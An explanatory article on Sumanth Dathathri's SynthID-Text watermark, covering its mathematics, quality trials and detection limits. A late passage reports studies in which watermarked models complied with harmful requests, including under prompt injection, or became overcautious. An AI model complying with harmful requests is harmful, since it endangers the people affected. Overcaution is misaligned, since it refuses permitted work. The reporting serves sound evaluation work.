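# Sumanth Dathathri on AI text watermarking and content provenance

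## Who Sumanth Dathathri is and what he has said in public

Sumanth Dathathri is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. He is best known for his work on SynthID-Text, a method for watermarking text written by a language model. As the model writes, software slightly biases its choice of words according to a secret number called the watermarking key. This creates a statistical pattern that readers do not notice, but that someone with the key can later test for. Watermarks are one source of provenance, which is information about where content came from and how it was made.

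Dathathri, See and colleagues described the method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in *Nature* in October 2024. Dathathri was the first of 24 authors. Google was already using the method in its Gemini chatbot, which was, to the team's knowledge, the first use of such a watermark at scale. SynthID is a wider family of Google watermarks that also covers images, audio and video. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Anthropic now puts statistical watermarks into the text its Claude models write, and OpenAI is testing them for ChatGPT.

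Dathathri has made few public statements about AI text watermarking or content provenance. Nearly everything published under his name is co-written, and his co-author Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research at DeepMind, spoke for the project in the press.

### Earlier research

Dathathri earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in Richard Murray's group. According to the group's site, Murray Wiki's *Sumanth Dathathri*, he graduated in March 2020 and went on to DeepMind. His thesis, listed in Caltech Library's *Murray, Richard*, has a title that begins "Scalable Synthesis and Verification". Verification here means proving that a system will stay within stated bounds for a whole range of inputs, whereas ordinary testing only tries examples. On his undated personal site, *Sumanth Dathathri*, he describes his research in one line: "I work on designing reliable efficient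 autonomous systems." This is one of his few public statements in the first person, and it is not about watermarking.

The same site lists a preprint on training neural networks to provably meet requirements on their behaviour over time. Four of his co-authors on the preprint, Johannes Welbl, Sven Gowal, Po-Sen Huang and Kohli, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, so part of the watermarking team had worked together before.

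His best-documented earlier work on language models dates from an internship at Uber AI. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, wanted to steer a finished model towards a topic or a mood without retraining it. They paired the model with a small classifier. The model supplies *p*(*x*), the probability of a text *x*; the classifier supplies *p*(*a* | *x*), the probability that the text has some attribute *a*, such as a positive tone. What they wanted to sample from was the combination

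*p*(*x* | *a*) ∝ *p*(*a* | *x*) · *p*(*x*).

Before each new word, the software calculates which small change to the model's internal state would most raise the classifier's score, adjusts the state in that direction three to ten times, and then has the model generate the word. It also keeps the output close to what the unmodified model would be likely to produce, which stops the text from becoming nonsense. In tests with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, steering raised the share of passages that human annotators judged to be on topic from 11.1% to 46.9%. Average fluency fell from 3.60 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

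Like the 2019 method, SynthID-Text leaves the trained model alone and intervenes while the text is being written, but its aim is quite different. The 2019 method changes what the text is about, which made the text slightly less fluent. The version of the watermark that Google put into Gemini is supposed to leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average and the text no worse.

### How a language model draws its words

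A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Dathathri and colleagues write the probability of token *x*<sub>t</sub> after the tokens that precede it as *p*<sub>LM</sub>(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub><t</sub>). The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length.

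Suppose someone asks a chatbot for its favourite fruit, and the reply so far reads "My favourite fruit is the". The model might give "apple" a probability of 0.5, "mango" 0.3 and "fig" 0.2, and almost nothing to every other word. The chatbot then picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, so over many repetitions about half the replies will name the apple and a fifth the fig. Operators can change the probabilities with a setting called temperature, which makes them more or less even, and with top-*k* sampling, which discards all but the *k* most likely tokens (100 in the *Nature* experiments).

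Entropy is a measure of how much real choice the model has at a given step. It is high at the opening of a short story and close to zero after "The capital of France is", where only one continuation makes sense.

A generative watermark supplies its own randomness for choosing tokens. In SynthID-Text, the software runs the last four tokens and the watermarking key through a hash function, a fixed procedure that scrambles its inputs into a number that looks random. This number, the seed, guides a knockout procedure called Tournament sampling, which chooses among the tokens the model has proposed. The choice looks random to an onlooker, but anyone with the key can recompute the seed at every position in a finished text and measure how well the tokens agree with it. Strong agreement over many tokens is evidence of the watermark. The test requires only the text and the key, which matters because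 language models are expensive to run and their owners often keep them private.

### The alternatives the *Nature* paper weighs

Dathathri and colleagues begin by comparing several ways to find out whether a machine wrote a text, including watermarking during generation.

The most direct method is for a company to store everything its model has ever written and check a suspect text for matches. They object that the archive has to be enormous, that providers have to coordinate, and that storing every user's conversations raises privacy concerns. Paraphrasing weakens watermarks, however, and the work they cite on record-keeping, by Krishna and colleagues, presents this kind of retrieval as an effective defence against it.

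Post hoc detection needs neither an archive nor any help from the company that runs the model. It judges the finished text, either from statistical features or with a classifier, a program trained on examples of human and machine writing. That makes it the only option for text from a provider that does not cooperate. The *Nature* team counts several things against it:

- Its performance is inconsistent, and poor on kinds of text unlike those in its training data.
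- It may wrongly accuse some groups more often than others, non-native speakers among them.
- It depends on a difference between human and machine prose that may shrink as models improve, so its makers have to keep retraining it.

One kind of watermark edits the text after the model has written it, by swapping in synonyms or inserting special Unicode characters. Another alters the training data so that the model produces marked output when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. This helps an owner who suspects that somebody is using a model without permission, but it cannot label the model's ordinary output, because the mark appears only with the trigger. According to the team, both kinds can leave noticeable traces in the text.

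Dathathri and his colleagues chose generative watermarking because it let them closely control the effect on quality and added little computation. Both matter to a company that serves a chatbot to millions of people, so the choice is easy for such a company to defend. But the method doesn't help a teacher with an essay of unknown origin unless the student used a model that applies it. The team writes that no detection method is foolproof and that many of these approaches work better together. Their main experiments compare SynthID-Text with other generative watermarks, and their case against record-keeping and post hoc detection rests mostly on earlier studies.

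### The public record, May 2024 to early 2025

Google DeepMind's blog post *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (14 May 2024) is the first public document to connect Dathathri with the project. It announced that Gemini's text would now carry a watermark. The post has no byline, but its acknowledgements credit "Sumanth Dathathri and Pushmeet Kohli" with leading the text project and thank Huang and Welbl for helping to start it. In the company's words, SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" for identifying AI content but is "an important building block" for better tools. The post does not attribute these words to Dathathri or Kohli.

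Kohli did speak to the press about the launch. In Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text*, he said the tool changes AI-generated content "in a way so that it remains detectable in the future".

The *Nature* paper followed on 23 October 2024, and the code came out the same day in a software library run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The accompanying post, Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), is the nearest thing to a public statement by Dathathri outside the scientific literature, and the only article on his Hugging Face profile. The post calls the ability to identify AI-generated content "essential to promoting trust in information" and says it helps against misattribution and misinformation. It also says the method was not designed to stop determined adversaries directly.

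Even this is weak evidence of his own voice. The post includes thanks to two colleagues on behalf of "the authors". Its passage on limitations repeats DeepMind's May announcement almost word for word, including the examples of edits that the watermark survives, so whoever drafted it was working from company text.

The October press coverage named Dathathri but quoted Kohli instead. The publisher's press release, which Scimex ran as *Can we 'watermark' AI-generated text so we know where it came from?*, credits the scheme to Dathathri, Kohli and colleagues and quotes nobody. A *Nature* editorial, which the University of Maryland reposted as *AI watermarking must be watertight to be effective*, also describes the research as the work of Dathathri and his colleagues.

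Kohli's fullest remarks are in Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*. He said a useful watermark must leave the text's meaning and quality unchanged, have a precise and accurate detector, and use little enough computing power to run at a large scale. "It's no use if you have a very sophisticated method", he said, if it cannot keep up with the amount of content that AI models produce around the world. He described the tool's accuracy as very high but "not 100% foolproof". He also said developers elsewhere could build the tool into their own systems with their own private keys.

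Kohli told MIT Technology Review, in a remark that Euronews (2024) reprinted, that other developers could now use the technology to check whether a text had come from their own models. In a statement that appears in Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content*, he said that the marks do not take away from "the quality, accuracy, creativity or speed" of text generation, a list that also comes directly from the May blog post.

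Reporters sought outside opinions from researchers such as John Thickstun of Cornell University, in the Axios piece. No press interview with Dathathri from these months has been found.

Dathathri gave a talk in BuzzRobot's series of online lectures on AI research, which BuzzRobot announced early in 2025 in *Watermarking AI-generated content with SynthID-Text by Google DeepMind*. BuzzRobot's event page, *SynthID-Text*, gives the attendance as 138. He was to cover the technical details of the system, how it works with the methods companies use to speed up text generation, and the trial on nearly 20 million Gemini responses.

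No recording or transcript of the talk has surfaced, and the announcements are poor evidence of what Dathathri said. In the newsletter, the organiser warns that "bad actors" could use AI text to spread misinformation and "harm the entire Internet ecosystem", which is much stronger language than anything in the paper. Much of the event page follows the paper's abstract so closely that it adds nothing about his views.

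### What first authorship does and does not show

In computer science, the first author of a paper has usually done the largest share of the work, and the last is often the senior figure who oversaw it. Dathathri is the first author of the *Nature* paper and Kohli is the last, which is consistent with DeepMind crediting both as leaders. It is therefore safe to treat Dathathri as a central figure in the design and testing of SynthID-Text, and to assume that he stands behind the paper's results.

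The 2019 paper on steering includes an unusually specific note listing each author's contributions by initials. According to the note, Dathathri led the project, wrote the implementation, ran all the modelling experiments, and co-led the writing with Rosanne Liu and Jason Yosinski. The note covers only tasks, so it doesn't show which authors insisted on a caveat or would have preferred a stronger claim.

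Dathathri's own views are harder to infer from a paper with 24 authors. All of them worked for Google or Google DeepMind and were writing about a product their employer had already launched, so the paper has to serve as a company position as well as a scientific one. Some views are plainly shared. Kohli's three properties, for instance, match the requirements of quality, detectability and efficiency in the paper's abstract, and it would be odd if Dathathri disagreed with them. It is also accurate to say that Dathathri and his co-authors write that no detection method is foolproof, but the joint texts give no basis for saying what he thinks about questions they don't address, such as whether governments should make watermarks compulsory.

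## The claim that text can be marked without making it worse

Dathathri and colleagues claim that SynthID-Text can mark a text without lowering its quality. They argue mathematically that the method can leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average, and write that its properties "can be configured to guarantee text quality preservation". They also cite experiments in which user feedback, side-by-side ratings and automatic tests all indicate that the mark "causes no loss in text quality".

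Both arguments apply only to the configuration the team calls non-distortionary, which Google put into Gemini. The paper also describes a distortionary configuration that leaves a stronger mark but reduces the text's quality somewhat. The claim therefore covers only one configuration of one watermark, and the settings matter when other people test it.

### How Tournament sampling chooses a token

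For each new token, Tournament sampling goes through these steps:

1. The software computes the seed from the key and the last four tokens.
2. From the seed, it works out a g-value of 0 or 1 for every token in every round. Each value is equally likely, and a token that scores 1 in one round may score 0 in the next.
3. It draws candidates from the model's distribution. A tournament of three rounds needs eight candidates, and the same token can appear more than once.
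4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher g-value for that round goes through, and a random choice settles ties.
5. The winners meet in new pairs, which the next round's g-values decide. The last one left becomes the next token of the text.

The *Nature* experiments generally use 30 rounds. Running every round literally would require 2<sup>30</sup> candidates, more than a billion, for each token. But a simple formula gives each round's effect on the probabilities, so a program can apply it 30 times and then make a single draw.

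Only tokens that the model could already produce can enter the tournament, so the watermark can make those tokens more or less likely but cannot introduce others.

### One round in numbers

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the version of SynthID-Text that the company uses. It includes the example "The weather today was cold and…". Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.5, "grey" 0.3 and "windy" 0.2, and that in this round only "grey" has a g-value of 1.

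The software draws two candidates, and "grey" wins if either one is "grey". The chance that neither is "grey" is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so "grey" wins with probability 0.51. The other two words share the remaining 0.49 in their original proportions, which gives "overcast" 0.35 and "windy" 0.14.

In general, a round with two competitors changes a token's probability from *p* to

*p*(1 + *g* − *r*),

where *g* is the token's own g-value and *r* is the total probability of all tokens with a g-value of 1. To see why, take a token with *g* = 0. It can win only if both competitors score 0, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and it wins a share *p*/(1 − *r*) of those matches. Multiplying the two gives *p*(1 − *r*). A token with *g* = 1 wins a share *p*/*r* of the matches that contain at least one high scorer. Those matches have probability 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> = *r*(2 − *r*),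 so the result is *p*(2 − *r*).

Going from 0.3 to 0.51 is a big change for "grey". However, another seed could just as easily have favoured a different word. With three words there are eight possible sets of g-values, all equally likely:

| Words with *g* = 1 | overcast | grey | windy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| overcast | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| grey | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
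| windy | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| overcast, grey | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| overcast, windy | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| grey, windy | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| all three | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **average** | **0.50** | **0.30** | **0.20** |

The averages are exactly the model's original probabilities. This holds for any vocabulary, because *g* and *r* both average one half, so 1 + *g* − *r* averages 1. Each later round starts from the previous round's probabilities and uses fresh g-values, so the averages stay the same through all 30 rounds.

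This no longer holds when three candidates meet in each match. "Grey" then wins the example round with probability 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup> = 0.657, which is a stronger push and so leaves a stronger mark. But averaged over the eight sets of g-values, the probabilities are now about 0.485, 0.306 and 0.209, so the most likely word has lost a little probability to the other two.

In the distortionary configuration, each match has more than two competitors. In the *Nature* tests, this configuration reduced quality less than Soft Red List did at the same detection rate. Soft Red List is an earlier watermark that directly raises the probability of a secret part of the vocabulary. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), an outside study, used SynthID-Text with only two competitors because stronger settings would "notably degrade the text quality".

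### From one token to many responses

Earlier researchers had used "non-distortionary" and similar terms for several different properties. Dathathri and colleagues separate them into levels:

- Single-token non-distortion means that the probabilities of the next token, averaged over the seed, match the model's own. Two competitors per match are enough to secure this.
- Single-sequence non-distortion means that the same is true of whole responses: on average, any given text is as likely with the watermark as without it.
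- Non-distortion over several sequences extends the guarantee to a series of responses taken together.

The single-token guarantee can fail to protect a longer text because the seed depends on only four tokens. If the same four tokens turn up twice in a response, they produce the same seed, which biases the model toward the same next word both times. Earlier work had found that this kind of repeated bias can send a model into loops.

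To prevent this, the software keeps a record of the four-token contexts it has already used. When a context comes up again, the software draws the next token normally, without marking it. The team calls this repeated context masking. The scheme has single-sequence non-distortion if the record covers one response, and the guarantee extends to *K* responses if the record covers the last *K*. A longer record takes more computation and makes the mark harder to detect, because more tokens go unmarked.

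The team chose to keep the record for one response only. They say this preserves quality and gives good detectability, with "some reduction to inter-response diversity". Suppose a thousand people ask for the same sentence about the weather, and every reply reaches the words "was cold and". With the same key, all the replies get the same seed. Without the watermark, about 300 would continue with "grey". With it, the number could be far higher or close to zero, although any single reply would look normal.

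Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, proved that this narrowing is unavoidable. Any watermark that preserves the probabilities on average over keys cannot raise the average entropy of the next token, and the losses add up over rounds. In the weather example, one round lowers the entropy from 1.49 bits to an average of 1.37. After 30 rounds, a single word usually has most of the probability. The *Nature* team found that SynthID-Text still kept more variety for a given level of detection than Gumbel sampling, the best earlier non-distortionary method.

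### The evidence from Gemini, raters and timing

For the live experiment, Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Dathathri and colleagues compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down across about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The team concluded that watermarking makes a negligible difference to the quality and usefulness of responses, as people judge them, over a wide variety of real conversations.

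This is good evidence against any large or general loss of quality, but the measure is coarse. Both rates are shares of the clicks received, so unrated responses do not count. Users who clicked were judging a whole reply, without seeing what the other model would have written. A small loss confined to one kind of task could easily go unnoticed in the total.

In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unmarked answers side by side for 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of English questions that need explanations several sentences long. The answers came from Gemma 7B-IT, a small open Google model. Raters judged grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality, and the team found no significant preference on any of the five, whether or not it counted ties. It also published the answers and ratings. But explanatory prose is an easy case for a watermark,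 since there are usually many good ways to word an explanation.

The results of automatic tests matched the raters' judgments. The mark made no significant difference to scores on standard benchmarks or to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

Benchmark scores can miss real damage, however. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) tested several watermarks on multiple-choice medical questions. With most watermarks and models, accuracy barely fell, even when the mark was strong, but the reasoning behind the answers sometimes became much worse, with invented facts and misread data. Language models that clinicians had validated judged the reasoning. For reasoning models, the study recommends marking only the final answer, which it found prevents the damage. SynthID-Text might do better or worse than the group as a whole, but an unchanged benchmark score would not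 show that any watermark is harmless.

The slowdown is easier to measure. Gemma 7B-IT took 15.527 milliseconds per token without the watermark and 15.615 with 30 rounds of Tournament sampling, an increase of 0.57%. Gumbel sampling added 0.26% and Soft Red List 0.28%. The extra work is the same for a model of any size, so the percentage would be smaller for a larger model.

Large services also use speculative sampling, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The team offers two ways to combine this with a watermark. One keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow generation. The other is guaranteed to keep the speed only if the watermark is single-token non-distortionary, and it may weaken the watermark. In a test of the faster version, Gemma 2B-IT proposed three tokens at a time to Gemma 7B-IT, which accepted about as many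 with the watermark as without it.

### What the average leaves open

The guarantee applies to an average over seeds. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* that the probabilities match when averaged over "fresh watermark randomness". A long, varied text comes close to providing this because its four-token contexts keep changing, so the watermark's pushes in different directions largely cancel out. Repeating one prompt many times under one key does not provide this randomness.

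*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes a statistical test that lets outsiders detect a watermark without the key, by querying a model repeatedly. Applied to SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B, the test gave a median *p*-value of 0.000 over 100 runs. This doesn't contradict the *Nature* paper, which contains no guarantee that a fixed key leaves the probabilities unchanged after a particular context.

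This hardly matters for most prose, but it could matter more when software acts on the text. Suppose a model assigns 60% to the right email address and 40% to a wrong one. Without a watermark, it gets the address wrong 40% of the time, and trying again may help. With the watermark, the error rate averaged over keys is still 40%, but under one key, after the same four tokens, 30 rounds will usually select the same address on almost every try. The watermark makes errors more repeatable without making them more common overall, so retrying is a less useful safeguard.

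Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax*, published on 17 September 2026, tests watermarked models as agents, which call tools and take actions. Lasso sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The study did use the non-distortionary configuration, the one the claim is about. According to Blanco (2026), in *Watermarking IA*, the study ran Hugging Face's published code unmodified with 30 rounds.

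Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Lasso*, reports that each marked run was paired with an unmarked run that had the same inputs, random seed, batch and order, which is an important control. Lasso repeated the comparison at three temperatures on a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Vaughan-Nichols and Blanco both report that six of seven models scored lower with the watermark, though Lasso's own summary mentions six models in total.

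The falls were not dramatic, as Nová points out in *AI watermarky mohou měnit chování chatbotů*, and some calls that had failed before now worked. A fall in six of the seven models is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because six or more would fall about one time in sixteen if the watermark moved each score up or down at random. The disagreement between paired runs is more informative, because gains and losses can cancel in a total. Blanco puts it at 16.8% of tool-calling decisions for Microsoft's phi-4. Some of that disagreement arises because a different random draw settles a close decision, but Lasso reports that on some models the watermark changed behaviour more than a change of temperature did.

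Lasso also tested whether models refused harmful requests. The mark made little difference when the request was plainly harmful, Nová writes. It made more difference under prompt injection, where an attacker tries to get the model to ignore its safety rules, and some watermarked models became less likely to refuse. Lasso Security says that the effect depends on the model and the key. That is compatible with the mathematics, since a guarantee averaged over all keys allows some keys to be worse than others. The guarantee doesn't protect a company that happens to have one of the worse keys, so Lasso's advice to test an agent again with the exact watermark settings it will use is sensible.

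*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) gave earlier evidence of the same problem with a different kind of watermark. In one example, a Llama model refused a harmful request, then complied once it was watermarked. Other models became too cautious. The Llama example used Soft Red List, which is distortionary, so it is weak evidence against the claim about SynthID-Text. The study largely restored the original behaviour by generating two to four watermarked responses and having another model pick the best, a remedy that may still be useful.

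Anthropic published a much more favourable report on 14 August 2026, a month before Lasso's. The company wrote that its internal tests had found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text, but it gave no figures and did not describe the tests. It also cited the Gemini experiment and the rater study, so its post adds only a little to what DeepMind had already found.

Anthropic says the watermark affects low-stakes choices, such as between "overcast" and "grey", and has nothing to act on where only one answer is right. This is true when the model gives nearly all the probability to the right answer. But a model can also split the probability between two options when only one is correct. In a tool call, as Blanco notes, the function name is usually easy to predict, while values such as a recipient or a file path are harder to predict. The watermark can then change a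 correct value to a wrong one, or the reverse.

Anthropic's support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, goes further by telling users that the watermark "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of a response. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objects to how absolute this claim is. Its author, John Gruber, had assumed from the wording that the company would use invisible characters, and he rejects any loss of clarity for a hidden mark. Anthropic can fairly reply that a chatbot's words are partly random, so there is no fixed original for the watermark to spoil. But the support page's promise covers each response, and the mathematics supports only a promise about averages.

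Lasso's results and Anthropic's can both be right, because Lasso tested open models on tool calls and refusals, while Anthropic reported on the content and readability of Claude's writing. A comparison of Claude's tool calls with the production watermark on and off is still missing, and only Anthropic can run it.

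## What a watermark can and cannot show about a text

A teacher who suspects that a chatbot wrote an essay may have any of four questions in mind:

- Did this particular model help to produce the text?
- Did it write all of the text?
- Did any AI write it?
- Did a human write it?

These questions can have different answers for the same essay. Suppose a student writes an essay in Polish, has Claude translate it into English, and adds a last paragraph from another company's chatbot. Claude helped produce the text but did not write all of it. Another AI wrote the last paragraph, and the student supplied most of the ideas.

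A detector with one key gives evidence only on whether the model that uses that key helped write a text. Anthropic says its key can be used to answer only the question "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?", and that a mark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Other companies' models have different keys, and perhaps different methods, so Anthropic's detector finds no mark in their text. Google DeepMind says SynthID helps people identify whether content, "or part of it", came from Google's AI tools.

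A watermark implies that some AI took part in producing the text, because the watermarked model is an AI. The absence of a watermark shows much less, since the text may come from a model that doesn't use one, or may be too short or too heavily edited for the mark to be detected. Anthropic says that several older Claude models may not mark text reliably when a developer changes settings such as the temperature. If a text is long and varied, a negative result is reasonable evidence that the watermarked model didn't write it in its present form, but it is never evidence that a human did.

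### How a detector scores a text

The detector recomputes the seed at each position and works out the g-values of the token that actually appears there. The simplest score that Dathathri and colleagues describe is the average of all these g-values:

Score(*x*) = (1/*mT*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>*ℓ*</sub> *g*<sub>*ℓ*</sub>(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *r*<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *T* is the number of tokens, *m* is the number of rounds and *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the seed at position *t*.

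A person writing without the key cannot favour tokens with high g-values, so about half the values will be 1 and the score will be close to 0.5. Tournament sampling favours tokens with a value of 1, so marked text tends to score higher. The detector reports a mark if the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but makes the detector miss more marked texts.

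The team also offers a weighted average, which counts some rounds more than others, and a Bayesian score, which is trained on marked and unmarked text to estimate the probability that a text carries the mark. The main experiments used the Bayesian score.

### Why length and entropy decide the result

A single round with two candidates is enough to show the effect. The chance that both candidates are the same token is Σ*p*<sup>2</sup>, the sum of the squared probabilities. In that case there is no real contest, and the winner's g-value averages 0.5. If the candidates differ, the winner scores 0 only when both score 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so its g-value averages 0.75. Putting the two cases together gives an expected g-value of

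0.5 + (1 − Σ*p*<sup>2</sup>)/4.

Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, give the same result in the form (3 − Σ*p*<sup>2</sup>)/4.

The expected g-value is 0.655 for the three words in the weather example, which have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It is about 0.51 for a choice between two words with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, barely above the 0.5 expected for unmarked text.

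The difference is easier to detect in a longer text, because random variation in the score shrinks with length. For an unmarked text of *T* tokens, the standard error is 0.5/√*T*, which is 0.05 for 100 tokens. If every choice were like the weather example, a typical marked text of 100 tokens would score 3.1 standard errors above chance. Only one or two in a thousand unmarked texts would score that high. The more predictable text would score only 0.2 standard errors above chance at 100 tokens, and it would need about 25,000 tokens to be as easy to detect as the first is at 100.

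At a 1% false-positive rate, this one-round detector would catch about 80% of the varied texts at 100 tokens but only about 2% of the predictable ones, hardly more than the share of unmarked texts it would flag by mistake.

The real system collects more evidence from each token by using many rounds, but all the rounds draw on the same limited entropy. In the weather example, the expected g-value falls from 0.655 in the first round to 0.642 in the second, and it keeps falling as the probability concentrates on one word. If one word has all the probability from the start, extra rounds add no evidence.

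### Essays, factual answers, code and proofreading

A watermark works well in an essay, because most sentences can be worded in many ways, but less well in factual answers. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that begins "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where the only correct next word is "Mathematica". A history essay full of names, dates and quotations will therefore carry a weaker watermark than a personal essay of the same length.

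Watermarks are even harder to detect in code. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), Fernandez, Sander and colleagues at Meta had language models reword existing texts while adding a watermark. They tested several schemes, including SynthID-Text and Gumbel sampling. With Gumbel sampling, a reworded passage from *A Christmas Carol* got a score that an unmarked text would match less than once in 50,000 tries. But they detected at most 4% of short Python programs reworded at a temperature of 1, with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

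That result probably understates how well code can be watermarked. The programs in the two test sets averaged only 80 and 180 tokens, and rewording a finished program leaves less freedom than writing a new one. A long program with plenty of comments and freely chosen variable names should carry a stronger watermark.

The largest model they tried on code had 70 billion parameters, and they could not detect its watermark at that threshold even after raising the temperature to 1.4. This fits the *Nature* paper's remark that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token. Watermarks, like post hoc detectors, may therefore work less well as models improve.

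Proofreading gives a watermark little to act on, even though the model writes out the whole text again, because nearly every token is a copy of the original and the model gives it a probability close to 1. Anthropic says the few corrections may not be enough for the watermark to be detectable. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a watermark may still be detected in human writing that Claude only proofread. Both statements can be true, since detection depends on the text's length and how much Claude changed.

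When Claude translates a student's essay, it chooses every word, so the translation can carry as strong a watermark as an essay Claude wrote from scratch, even if all the ideas came from the student.

### The detection results in the *Nature* paper

Dathathri and colleagues tested detection mainly on answers to the ELI5 questions. They set the threshold so that 1% of human-written answers scored above it, then counted the watermarked answers that did. For 400-token answers (about 300 words) from Gemma 7B-IT at a temperature of 0.7, Omidi and colleagues report that 85% were detected with SynthID-Text and 73% with Gumbel sampling. SynthID-Text's advantage was larger at lower temperatures, where there is less entropy.

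In tests at 200 tokens, the distortionary configuration of SynthID-Text detected substantially more marked texts than Soft Red List for the same effect on quality. The team found that SynthID-Text worked consistently across languages, while a post hoc detector did poorly in languages missing from its training data.

At a detection rate of 85%, the detector still missed about one marked answer in seven, although nobody had edited them. The rate also depends heavily on the model and the task. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates eight standard statistical tests on three watermarks, including SynthID. For Gumbel sampling at the same temperature and length as in the *Nature* comparison, these tests missed at most 0.4% of marked texts, compared with 27% in DeepMind's experiment. The researchers had other models continue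 web pages, which probably left more entropy than Gemma's answers did. When they lowered the temperature to 0.3 and the length to 200 tokens, the same tests missed between 15.5% and 36.8%.

The ranking of the methods is also disputed. Fernandez and colleagues found that, under ordinary random sampling, Gumbel sampling balanced quality and detection better than SynthID-Text. They scored SynthID-Text with weighted and unweighted averages, whereas DeepMind used its trained Bayesian score, so the two comparisons do not directly contradict each other.

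In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), also from Meta, report that their own watermark, built on Gumbel sampling, is easier to detect than SynthID-Text. Their detector gives the least predictable tokens up to ten times the weight of the most predictable ones. To do this, it has to run a second language model over the text, which makes it less simple than a test that needs only the text and the key.

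A detector can also abstain when a text's score is unclear. Dathathri and colleagues describe one that they set to reach a 95% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate on the texts it did judge. The 95% therefore cannot be compared directly with the 85%, which covers every text. Abstaining is a good option when a wrong answer would be harmful, provided that the detector's users accept "unsure" as a result and don't treat it as suspicious.

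### When a person stands accused

Even when a detector's false-positive rate is 1%, far more than 1% of its accusations can be false if few of the texts it checks are watermarked. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays with a detector that has the 85% detection rate and 1% false-positive rate above. If 100 students handed in unedited text from the marked model, the detector flags 85 of them and about nine of the other 900, so about one accusation in ten is false. If only ten students did so, it flags eight or nine of them and about ten innocent students, so more than half the accusations are false.

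A school that intends to punish people needs a much stricter threshold, which a long marked text can meet. In the one-round weather example, a typical marked text of about 235 tokens scores higher than all but one in a million unmarked texts. For a longer, varied essay, an error by chance alone can be very unlikely.

This is true only if the detector's stated error rate is correct, and Fernandez and colleagues explain two ways it can be wrong. First, a repeated phrase produces the same seeds each time, so counting every repetition treats one chance result as several pieces of evidence. Counting each context only once fixes this. Second, people use some word sequences far more than others, so ordinary human writing can score systematically too high under an unlucky key.

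The Meta team therefore tried 50 keys for each set-up and kept the one whose scores on unmarked text were closest to the theoretical prediction. They then checked the false-positive rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. The 1% false-positive rate in the *Nature* paper comes from human answers to ELI5 questions, and the rate could differ for legal contracts or schoolwork. Any company that lets schools use its detector should publish error rates for student writing.

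Watermark detection has one advantage over post hoc detection for people accused of using AI. It doesn't measure style, so there is no obvious reason for a non-native speaker's simple or formal prose to score higher.

An accused student may have trouble checking the result, however. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, open to some businesses and to groups such as regulators, news media, researchers and educational organisations. Individual students are not listed, though the company plans to widen access. Its support page says that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive". Even a correct result cannot show whether a student broke the rules, because the student may have used Claude only to translate or to make edits that the school allows. Drafts and a conversation with the student are better evidence on that point.

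### Estimating how much of a text is marked

A score for a whole document is a poor guide to how much of it the model wrote. Suppose an essay of 1,000 tokens contains 100 marked tokens like those in the weather example. Scored alone, those 100 tokens would be 3.1 standard errors above chance, but the whole essay would be only about 1 standard error above. If a tenth of the tokens in a 10,000-token document are marked, the score is 3.1 again, so a long document can score high even when only a small share of it is marked.

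*Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) estimates how much of a text is watermarked, on the grounds that a single number is easier to interpret and probably easier to get right than the exact location of the human-written parts. Sander and colleagues instead search for the watermarked passages. Their method still detected these passages confidently when they were surrounded by ten times as much unmarked text, a level of dilution at which scores for the whole document failed.

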